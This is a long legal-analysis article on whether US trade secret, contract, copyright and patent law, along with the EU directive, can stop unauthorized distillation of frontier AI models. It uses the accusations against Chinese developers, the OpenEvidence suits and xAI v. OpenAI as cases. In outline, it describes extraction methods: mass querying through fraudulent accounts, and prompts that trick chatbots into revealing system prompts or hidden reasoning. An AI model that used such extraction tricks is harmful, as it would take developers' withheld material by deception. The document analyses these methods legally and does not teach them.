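# Trade secret, contract and unfair competition law against AI model distillation, and what legal protection does to safety incentives

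## What distillation takes from a model, and why copyright and patents rarely stop it

Distillation means training one artificial intelligence (AI) model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Most distillation is uncontroversial, as when a developer shrinks its own large model into a cheaper one or a university lab builds a small model for research. The dispute concerns distillation that the teacher's owner forbids. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three US companies whose models are among the most capable of their time (frontier models), say that rivals, mostly Chinese, train competing products on their models' answers without permission and on a very large scale. It is unclear which law could stop this, since trade secret law, contract, unfair competition law and the statutes against computer intrusion all predate the practice. It is also unclear whether stopping it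 would make AI safer. A developer whose work rivals cannot copy might spend more on safety because it has more time and money, or less because it has fewer competitors and critics to worry about.

### From prompt to student

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and picks one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions or trillions of learned numbers that make it up, so that the tokens in the training text become more probable. In distillation, that text comes from another model, called the teacher, instead of the usual web pages, books and human-written examples.

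Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. (Helen Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board.) In that early form, the student learned from all the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers, whereas ordinary training would give it only the right answer. For example, if the teacher gives a photograph 70% for "wolf", 25% for "husky" and almost nothing for "teapot", the student can learn that wolves look like huskies, which it couldn't learn from the label "wolf" alone. Formally, if the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, training minimizes the sum −Σ p(i) log q(i) over all possible answers i, which is smallest when q equals p.

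Companies that sell a frontier model through an API, the interface through which outside software sends questions and receives answers, mostly return text and withhold the full probabilities. A distiller can compensate by collecting more answers, because the average loss of a student trained on many answers sampled from the teacher approaches the same sum. The student then comes to resemble the teacher on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent, and less reliably on others.

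A small academic project shows the usual steps of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They then used the examples to further train an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without needing to query o1 again. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes the project.

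*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes four uses of a teacher model. A distiller can have the teacher write new training problems and solutions, or get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which many US developers hide to prevent distillation. The teacher can also remove errors and duplicates from a dataset. Finally, it can grade the student's repeated attempts at a hard problem, and training then reinforces the attempts that scored well. Grading by a teacher matters most where correctness is hard to check. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large codebase still works after being converted from one programming language to another. Grading also complicates the legal analysis, because the student may never train on text the teacher wrote.

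To steal a model, a thief has to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, and take the file of weights, which Toner puts at several terabytes for a leading model. Whoever holds that file can run and modify the model itself. A distiller never sees the file and ends up with another model, often of a different design, that behaves like the teacher in some respects. Toner told the committee that distillation cannot take a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training. CNAS is not reassured, because the money US companies have spent on guarding their weights does nothing to stop a customer who only asks questions. How much a student gains, and whether the teacher's safeguards survive the transfer, are disputed questions of fact.

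### Who distills

Nearly everyone in the AI industry uses distillation. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers build custom versions of its models by distillation, and the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and says that frontier developers routinely apply it to their own models.

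Companies also distill each other. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 Musk, who was suing OpenAI, admitted under questioning in an Oakland courtroom that his AI company, xAI, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. TechRound quotes him as saying, "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies." He added that using other AIs to "validate" one's own is standard practice, though this is milder than training on them. Musk had an obvious interest in making the conduct sound normal, but he had no apparent reason to invent an admission against his own company in front of OpenAI's lawyers.

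A court can therefore learn little from the technique itself, because sending prompts, keeping the answers and training on them involves the same steps whether or not the teacher's owner agrees. According to Caixin Global (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia made this point in a letter it published in July, which urged US policymakers to distinguish legitimate development methods from unauthorized data acquisition. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face co-signed the letter.

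### The accusations

OpenAI's complaint concerns DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose R1 model sent technology shares down in January 2025 by performing nearly as well as US models at a much lower reported cost. OpenAI raised the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). The News International reported that OpenAI also alleged in the memo that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had used intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

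Eleven days later, Anthropic gave the first detailed figures. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the three companies got around this with the help of resellers. In June, in a letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of what it called the largest known campaign against it (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters).

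| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | part of about 24,000 | Anthropic |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | Freifeld |

The Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Spread evenly, that is about 26 exchanges per account per day, roughly what a busy office worker might send, so no single account need look odd. Anthropic says it recognizes a campaign by looking across accounts for huge numbers of repetitive prompts, all aimed at a few valuable skills such as coding and tool use. To identify who was behind the three campaigns it reported in February, it relied on network addresses, the data attached to requests and, in some cases, what other companies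 had seen on their own platforms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust, even though Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and was asking for government action.

The raw counts also need careful interpretation. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good solutions. It concludes that even a third of Lambert's total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but a third is about 8 to 20 times larger. The companies' shares were also unequal. DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges, or between one and four billion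 tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than that single stage of R1 used. The counts for MiniMax and Alibaba are far larger.

The US government has taken up the companies' cause. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, sent agencies a memo describing "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open model that Moonshot ranked just behind the best US models. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3. He did not explain how the government knew, and Moonshot did not answer a request for comment, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

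The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published on 8 September by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They listed the US models each company had drawn on and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, highlighted the agencies' remark that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million omits the cost of the data it got by distillation.

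Some of the agencies' details conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and its sister model V3, but one of the dozen, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released by Anthropic in September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed, so only later updates to R1 and V3 could have drawn on them. The dates may be imprecise and the main charge still true, but a plaintiff could not use this list in court as it stands.

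Chinese officials have repeatedly rejected the accusations. PC Gamer reported that the embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander". After the charge about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry again argued that both countries use distillation. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson then called distillation a neutral technique, said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry spoke of unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation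 advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). Chinese regulators were slightly softer in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, but committed to nothing.

The Reuters investigation is the best evidence that comes from neither the US nor the Chinese government. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and official documents. They found researchers openly using US models to produce training data, companies building software to automate the work, and a state that encourages distillation in general without telling anyone to distill American models. These findings establish that the practice is common in China, but not how much Chinese progress depends on it. A US official told Reuters that distillation is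 the main reason the gap with the US has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A published paper that mentions GPT-4o also does not show that its authors used a false account.

### Copyright

When someone copies a film or a program, the owner first thinks of copyright. A distiller might be said to copy three things from a model, and Hulse, Newby and colleagues at the US law firm Fenwick found problems with a copyright claim over each in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*.

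The teacher's training code certainly qualifies for copyright, but a distiller never sees it.

The distiller does copy the model's outputs, but in the United States these mostly have no copyright. The law requires a human author, as a court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, and the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the result. Commenters had asked the Office to support changing the law for the sake of international competition, but it declined. Even a more generous rule would probably favor the distiller over the model's developer, because the distiller writes the prompts and so is the human who might shape an output enough to count as its author.

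A developer could also argue that the student model itself is an unlicensed copy or adaptation of the teacher. Hulse and colleagues think this argument faces serious obstacles, since weights are a mass of numbers, the student may have a quite different architecture, and copyright covers only expression. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds older cases that support the same conclusion. In *Lotus v. Borland*, an appeals court treated a spreadsheet program's menu commands as a method of operation, which copyright does not cover, and a model's way of working through a problem looks more like a method than like expression. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone*, the Supreme Court held that hard work alone earns no copyright, so the billions a developer spends on training do not by themselves make a model protectable.

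Legislators could change the rule, but Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that they should not, because copyright in outputs would give AI companies control over what other people do with text the companies did not write. The right would be hard to limit to distillers, because it would also cover every student essay, web page and line of software that a model helped to produce.

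### Patents

Patents look more promising at first because they cover how things work. Hulse and colleagues suggest that patents might be a "silver bullet". They propose patenting the process of taking a teacher model that is itself new and inventive, generating outputs from it, and training a student on them. A further claim could cover any resulting student. The owner would not have to prove copying. Courts also often order infringers to stop, and Hulse and colleagues cite a finding that about four in five patent suits between competitors that reached a verdict of infringement ended in a permanent injunction.

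A patent requires a new invention, and distillation has been public since 2015, so the novelty has to lie in the teacher. The inventor must describe the invention well enough for others in the field to reproduce it, and frontier developers keep that information secret. Patents take years to obtain, while frontier models replace one another within months. The owner would also have to show that a given student came from the patented teacher, which is difficult because a file of weights contains no record of where its training data came from. For this, Hulse and colleagues propose watermarks, statistical marks in the teacher's outputs that would leave a trace in the student, if the technology becomes good enough. A US process patent generally reaches only steps carried out in the United States, and the companies in the dispute train their models elsewhere. Sokhansanj observed in July 2026 that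 the frontier developers had not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

### What deterrence would take

A Chinese intellectual property specialist quoted by Caixin Global says the US companies have lobbied rather than sued because neither US nor Chinese law has a clear definition of distillation on which to base a claim. That is one of several gaps. To deter a distiller, a law has to let someone identify it behind thousands of accounts registered to other people. The law also has to make some part of the conduct unlawful without outlawing Google's distillation of its own models or the distillation that much of the industry does of other companies' models. Finally, it has to cost the distiller more than distilling saves.

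To win compensation, the owner has to identify the distiller, prove the wrong and collect. Let p be the chance that the owner does all three, C what the distiller then loses, and G what the distiller gained in time, computing and research. A company that weighs its options will stop only if p × C is greater than G. If owners succeed against one distiller in ten, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. Developers already close distillers' accounts, but this costs a distiller only the price of opening another.

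## Trade secret law and the right to reverse engineer

Information can be a trade secret even if no human wrote it and nobody could patent it, so a trade secret claim avoids the problems that defeat copyright and patent claims against distillers. The penalties are also heavy, since a US court can award the owner's losses plus any further gain to the taker, and can add exemplary damages of up to twice that sum if the taking was willful and malicious.

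The main federal trade secret statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, whose definitions are in section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. An owner has to prove that the information is a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that it relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Any model on sale to the public meets the commerce requirement. Nearly every state has a similar law, and an owner can sue under both federal and state law.

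### What the secret could be

Under section 1839, almost any technical or business information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, an article from the US law firm Steptoe, lists the parts of an AI system that developers guard most closely: the weights, the training data and methods, the safety guardrails, and the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first question.

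Selling a product does not give away the secret behind it, so a developer that sells a model's answers still has secret weights, just as a soda company still has a secret recipe. But a distiller gets only the answers, which the developer meant its customers to have. If the terms of service also give customers ownership of them, the developer may not even be the "owner" of the answers under the statute.

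In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler describes a theory that would close this gap. On this theory, the secret is the "aggregate of learned representations", meaning everything the model learned in an expensive training process, and the owner sells only controlled access to it. A distiller who collects enough of the model's answers then takes part of the secret without seeing any weights. The theory fits what developers complain about, because they have lost no files but fear losing the advantage they gained from training.

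The theory becomes hard to apply when the owner has to describe the secret. In *Neural Magic v. Meta*, a federal court in Massachusetts wanted a description clear enough for a layperson to understand, and judges expect an owner to separate what is secret from what is not. A frontier model's skills mix the two. It writes Python partly because the public web is full of Python, and partly because its developer spent heavily on training it to fix bugs. The developer would have to identify the second part, show that rivals lacked it, and then show that the distiller's model acquired that part and not just general competence. A collection of public facts can be a secret as a whole, so the mixture does not by itself defeat the claim, but a judge is unlikely to accept a description that covers everything the model has learned.

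Tishler also describes a narrower secret that would be easier to define. An engineer at a frontier developer may know which prompts best draw out its model's distinctive skills, and may take that knowledge to a rival that wants to distill the model. The former employer could then sue over the prompting method, as it could over any other know-how an employee took. This claim only helps against distillers who have hired an insider.

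### Answers that anyone can buy

The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, but they don't have to be perfect. Steptoe suggests filtering out prompts designed to trick the model, blocking answers that would expose hidden instructions, limiting the number of questions, and banning extraction in the terms of service. A court would probably find that frontier developers already do enough to protect the weights. The same measures do much less to make ordinary answers secret, because the developer's business is to give them to customers.

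For this reason, Sokhansanj concludes that distillation as the developers describe it is very unlikely to support a successful claim. Anyone with an account can get ordinary outputs, and a distiller with thousands of accounts still receives the same kind of answers. Sokhansanj would reach a different conclusion if distillers obtained full nonpublic reasoning, step-by-step records of an AI agent's actions, or the probabilities behind each word, but knew of no evidence that this was happening.

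The evidence on hidden reasoning is therefore important, but "reasoning" can mean two things. A user can ask a model to explain how it solved a problem, and the model writes a new explanation, which may or may not match the reasoning the developer hid. A user can also trick a model into printing the hidden text itself. CNAS reported that distillers try to get at reasoning that developers hide, but only the second method clearly yields something the developer withheld from everyone.

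The owner must also show that competitors could not readily discover the information by proper means. In July 2026 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies USA against XP Power. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*, the judges held that the trial court had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets could have been learned through lawful discovery or reverse engineering. A developer suing in California would presumably have to prove that its secrets could not readily be learned in these ways.

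Developers tell Congress that distillation lets a rival acquire a model's abilities quickly and cheaply. In court, a defendant could cite that statement as evidence that anyone can readily find out what the model has learned by querying it. The developer would then have to argue that querying the model in this way was improper.

### Why reverse engineering is lawful

Section 1839 defines improper means to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy (or persuading someone else to breach one), and espionage. It excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition". The American Bar Association (ABA), in *Reverse Engineering* (2017), reports that every state's trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, even when the maker used secrets to build the product.

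Trade secret law allows reverse engineering because few inventors would otherwise bother with patents. A patent expires and its owner has to publish the invention, whereas a trade secret can last forever without being published.

In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected Bicron's argument that federal patent law left no room for Ohio's trade secret law. A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation, and Bicron, which had recruited some of the division's employees, grew one within months of its founding. The Court reasoned that a patent stops everyone else from using the invention, while a trade secret owner has no claim against a rival who discovers the secret independently or works backward from the product. It described patent law as a barrier and wrote that trade secret law "functions relatively as a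 sieve". The freedom to reverse engineer is therefore part of why states may protect trade secrets.

*Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989) applied the same reasoning to strike down a Florida statute that made it illegal to copy a boat hull by using the finished hull to make a mold. Bonito had no patent on its hull, and the Court unanimously held that Florida had in effect granted patent-like rights to anyone who built a boat. The Court called reverse engineering an "essential part of innovation" and said the threat of it pushes inventors toward ideas good enough to patent. A state law that simply prohibited training on a publicly available model's answers would invite the same objection, though Congress could pass such a law.

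Distillation is not obviously reverse engineering. Reverse engineering usually means examining a thing to learn how it works, and the ABA also uses the term this way. A distiller trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's behavior, and may learn nothing about the teacher's design.

This argument, however, damages the developer's own case. If the distiller has learned nothing about the inside of the model, it is hard to say which secret it acquired. If it has learned something, it did so by querying a publicly sold product and working backward, which is close to the Supreme Court's description of reverse engineering in *Kewanee*. To avoid this problem, the developer would have to accept that some secret passed through the model's answers and argue that the distiller's methods were improper anyway.

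### Aerial photographs and insurance quotes

The classic authority for that argument is *E. I. duPont v. Christopher* (1970). DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. Before the roof was on, an unidentified client paid two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, to photograph the site from the air. An expert might have worked out the process from the pictures. The Christophers had not trespassed, broken any other law or betrayed any confidence, but the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, held that their conduct was improper. DuPont had taken reasonable precautions, and the judges refused to require an expensive temporary roof to prevent what they called a schoolboy's trick.

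A developer would argue that it too has taken sensible precautions, and that verifying every customer's identity in person, or closing its API, would be like DuPont building a roof over its unfinished plant. The comparison has some force where distillers use tricks that no ordinary customer would think of. But the Christophers photographed a plant that DuPont had shown to nobody, whereas a distiller queries a service that the developer advertises. The Fifth Circuit also said that a rival may learn a secret process by reverse engineering the finished product. The wording Congress adopted in 2016 is also narrower than the Texas rule that the Fifth Circuit applied. If "any other lawful means" is always proper, taking photographs from a legal flight might be proper too, unless a court called it espionage.

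*Compulife v. Newman* is closer to distillation. Compulife sells life insurance quotes from a secret database of premiums and lets the public look up individual quotes for free. Its competitors hired a hacker whose bot requested quotes for every combination of customer details in two postal areas and collected more than 43 million in four days. The trial judge ruled for the competitors, in part because anyone could see the quotes.

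The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that judgment in 2020. The judges accepted that a single quote was not a secret, but said that a large enough collection might be a protected part of the database. They also said that access by hand did not imply permission for access by bot, since "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could", and compared the bot to the airplane in *duPont*. They sent the case back without deciding whether this bot had taken enough or whether its use was improper. The trial court then found for Compulife, and in 2024 the Eleventh Circuit affirmed the trade secret ruling but did not condemn scraping in general.

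Tishler can easily imagine a court applying *Compulife* to distillation, while Sokhansanj thinks the case takes the argument as far as it can go, which is not far enough to cover distillation. Both rely on the 2020 ruling. The 2024 ruling is better for developers, because in it the court upheld liability for automated collection of answers that were all public.

The strongest objection to extending Compulife to distillation concerns what the bot took. Each quote was an entry in Compulife's secret database, so the 43 million quotes were a partial copy of it, and a judge could ask what share had been taken. A model composes each answer on request instead of storing a list of answers, and 43 million answers are not a measurable share of its weights. The aggregate theory is meant to connect the answers to the secret, but nobody has shown a court how to measure how much of an aggregate has been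 taken.

The difference between bots and people also matters less here, because Compulife built its free lookup page for people, whereas a developer sells API access for software to use. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, roughly a seventeenth of the rate at which the Compulife bot collected quotes, and legitimate business customers may send many questions too. The campaign's false accounts are more suspicious than its speed.

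California developers also face an older Ninth Circuit precedent, *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982). A lock maker kept confidential the list that matched its locks' serial numbers to their keys. Locksmiths had worked out many of the matches by picking customers' locks, and the Fanbergs collected these results and sold them as a book. The court, applying California law, found no improper means, because the locksmiths had reverse engineered locks whose owners were free to have them opened. The book contained many entries from a secret list, much as the scraped quotes did in *Compulife*, but the locksmiths had not lied to anyone to get them.

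### False names and broken contracts

The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so a distiller that invents thousands of customers faces a legal problem that the Fanbergs did not. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the model for most state trade secret laws, also commented that reverse engineering is lawful only if the person obtained the product itself fairly and honestly, such as by buying it on the open market.

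A distiller would reply that it lied only about who was asking, and that an honest customer would have received the same answers to the same questions. Whether this defense works should depend on what would have happened if the distiller had told the truth. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so an honest application from a company in Hangzhou would have failed, and the company got its answers because it lied. A US company has a better defense if the developer would have accepted it as a customer and it used extra accounts only to avoid a limit on questions. A court could also hold that a misrepresentation counts only if it is used to obtain a secret, and the question would again be whether the answers contain one.

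Breaking the terms of service is a weaker ground for a trade secret claim than lying. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a software company alleged that a rival had downloaded a trial copy of its program, accepted a license that banned reverse engineering, and then reverse engineered the program to build a competing one. Under California's statute, reverse engineering "alone" is not improper means, which leaves room for a claim when it is combined with other wrongdoing. The company argued that breaking the license was such wrongdoing, but a federal court in Los Angeles disagreed and dismissed the trade secret claim. Because this was a trial court ruling, it does not bind other courts.

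In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), Justice Carlos Moreno of the California Supreme Court had expressed similar doubts in a separate opinion. He did not think a company could use a consumer form contract to rewrite the statutory definition, particularly against people who had never agreed to the contract.

The wording of the federal statute supports the same conclusion. It covers breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a customer who promises not to train a competing model has not promised to keep the answers secret. The customer may publish them or show them to colleagues. Tishler, in the Beck Reed Riden article, considers the effect of the terms an open question, and says that a user who accepts them and then extracts answers in bulk is not an ordinary reverse engineer. That seems right, but it describes a breach of contract, for which the developer has a contract claim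 if the terms bind the user at all.

Contracts have more effect on the right to reverse engineer in the European Union. Article 3 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) lets a person learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. A person may also do this with a product lawfully in their possession, if no valid legal duty limits what they may learn from it. Lawyers commonly read the condition about duties as covering only the second case, so that a contract cannot stop someone from studying a publicly available product. One of the directive's explanatory recitals is broader, and allows contracts to restrict reverse engineering in general unless another law prevents it.

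A distiller in Europe would therefore argue that a chatbot open to anyone with an email address is available to the public. The developer would answer that it has released only a service, that the model has stayed on its own machines, and that every user first accepted a valid duty. If neither case fits, a court asks whether the conduct was consistent with honest commercial practices, and using 24,000 fraudulent accounts would be hard to defend. The developer would still have to show that the answers contained a secret.

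### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence, a US medical AI company, came closest to getting a ruling on whether prompts can be improper means. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting of the several in the suit.

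OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie got unlimited access by using the professional identification number of a medical provider in Florida, then sent dozens of prompts that mixed medical questions with requests for the chatbot's hidden instructions. OpenEvidence claimed its system prompt as the trade secret. It said it had encrypted its code, trained the model to resist such requests, banned them in its terms, and let only a handful of employees see the prompt.

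In its complaint, OpenEvidence drew a distinction that would help distillers. It accepted that companies test each other's chatbots, which it compared to a soda maker tasting a bottle from the shop. It objected to Pathway's prompts because they were aimed at the instructions behind the answers, which it compared to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. Distillers mostly collect the kind of answers that OpenEvidence treated as fair to test, although testing a chatbot for comparison is very different from training a rival on millions of its answers.

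Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not shown the court its system prompt, even under seal, and had described it with metaphors such as "brain" and "crown jewel". Some developers, including Anthropic, publish their system prompts, so a plaintiff should explain what makes its own special. The memorandum also argued that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to obtain the prompt. Pathway said that the chat lasted 15 minutes and that the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It said that Mullie had given a false number because, as a Canadian doctor, he had no real one to give, and that OpenEvidence's own lead engineer had posed as a credentialed physician on Pathway's service.

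Pathway was right that an attempt is not misappropriation, since section 1839 requires acquisition, disclosure or use. Good security can therefore weaken a lawsuit, because an owner whose model does not reveal its instructions has kept its secret and has little to sue over. A court can still issue an order against threatened misappropriation.

No judge ruled on these questions. After another medical technology company, Doximity, bought Pathway, OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 to press the same allegations in its existing case against Doximity (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). The defendants in that case argued that nothing was secret if any member of the public could get it by asking the chatbot. Steptoe reports that OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret and copyright claims, and that its contract claims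 later survived a motion to dismiss. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

OpenEvidence's third suit was the most like a distillation case. It accused Veracity Health of asking OpenEvidence's chatbot more than 600 carefully chosen questions to train an imitation. OpenEvidence sued over contract, false advertising and unfair competition, but did not claim trade secrets. Steptoe suggests this may be because outsiders can see questions and answers, but not hidden prompts or code. This suit also settled (*Bloomberg Law's OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

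Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* compares prompts of this kind to truth serum, and notes that the Pathway case left open whether information obtained that way is "readily ascertainable" by proper means. Three suits by one company prove little about the law, but the company that brought them had a strong incentive to win on trade secrets, where damages are larger, and it gave up the claim after the defendants challenged it.

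### Proving that a rival took and used the secret

Even if a court accepts that the information is a trade secret and finds that it was obtained by improper means, the developer still has to connect both to the defendant. xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how early in a case this requirement can matter.

xAI first sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted taking secrets about its Grok chatbot. A month later it sued OpenAI, which had recruited Li and other xAI staff. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in February 2026 with permission to try again. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Lin is quoted as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" and only to eight employees who left at around the same time.

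xAI filed a new version that concentrated on Li's recruitment, and on 15 June Lin dismissed that as well, this time for good. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) gives the reasons: xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in the presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

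A plaintiff normally sees the defendant's internal documents only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so it has to allege facts about what happened inside a rival's business before it can look there. xAI asked for six more months to strengthen its claims but did not get the extra time.

A developer whose model has been distilled has one advantage over xAI, which had to guess what OpenAI received. The developer has logs of every question and answer, so it can show exactly what left its servers. Under the federal statute, it need not show use if it can show that the defendant acquired a secret and knew, or had reason to know, that the means were improper. California's courts have been stricter. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a state appeals court held that possessing a secret without using it is not misappropriation, according to Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI Motion to Dismiss Granted*,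 which discusses Lin's February order.

The logs do not show who was behind the accounts, and a reseller may have bought access for several customers. If a developer can name individual researchers, as Anthropic says it can for DeepSeek, its allegation would be much stronger than xAI's. An allegation that accounts in China sent many similar questions and a Chinese model then improved would be about as weak as xAI's.

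Use is even harder to prove. In Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Tishler calls it one of the thorniest questions the xAI case would have reached. The weights alone cannot show whether a defendant trained on the answers it collected, and the defendant can say it used them only to check its own model, the milder practice Musk described in court. Training and checking both involve sending many structured questions and saving the replies, so the logs look the same. The defendant's own records would show which it did, but only if the case got far enough for the developer to see them and the defendant kept them somewhere a US court could reach.

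Trade secret claims become harder with each step away from the distiller. When a company releases a distilled model with open weights, thousands of startups may build on it. The statute covers people who use a secret and had reason to know that it came from someone who used improper means, so public accusations by the White House could count against a startup that downloads the model afterward. But such users have a defense under *Silvaco*. In that case, Intel had run software that allegedly contained another company's stolen code, and the court compared it to a person who eats a pie baked from a stolen recipe, who does not use the recipe as the baker does.

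### Ten thousand false accounts

An invented case shows how the elements combine. A foreign AI company pays a reseller to open 10,000 accounts under false names with a US developer that does not sell in the company's country. Each account sends 40 questions a day about programming and mathematics for 50 days, and the company collects 20 million worked solutions. The developer normally shows customers an answer and a short summary of the model's reasoning. In 400,000 of the exchanges (2%), the question contains a trick that makes the model print its hidden reasoning in full. The company trains its next model on all 20 million exchanges.

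- **The secret.** The 19.6 million ordinary solutions are what any customer would get. The developer has to rely on the aggregate theory for these, and to describe what the aggregate contains. The 400,000 hidden transcripts are a much better candidate, because the developer withheld them from every customer and they are valuable for training.
- **Reasonable measures.** The developer hid the reasoning, trained the model not to reveal it, banned extraction and closed accounts when it noticed them. If the trick had been circulating on public forums for months and the developer had done nothing, the company would argue that the transcripts were no longer secret.
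- **Improper means.** The company lied about who its customers were, and the developer would have refused an honest application. For the hidden transcripts the developer can add that the company tricked the model into revealing them. The company will say that typing questions into a public service is reverse engineering. On the ordinary solutions it has a good chance of winning that argument. On the transcripts it has a worse one, although no court has decided whether a misleading prompt to a machine is a misrepresentation.
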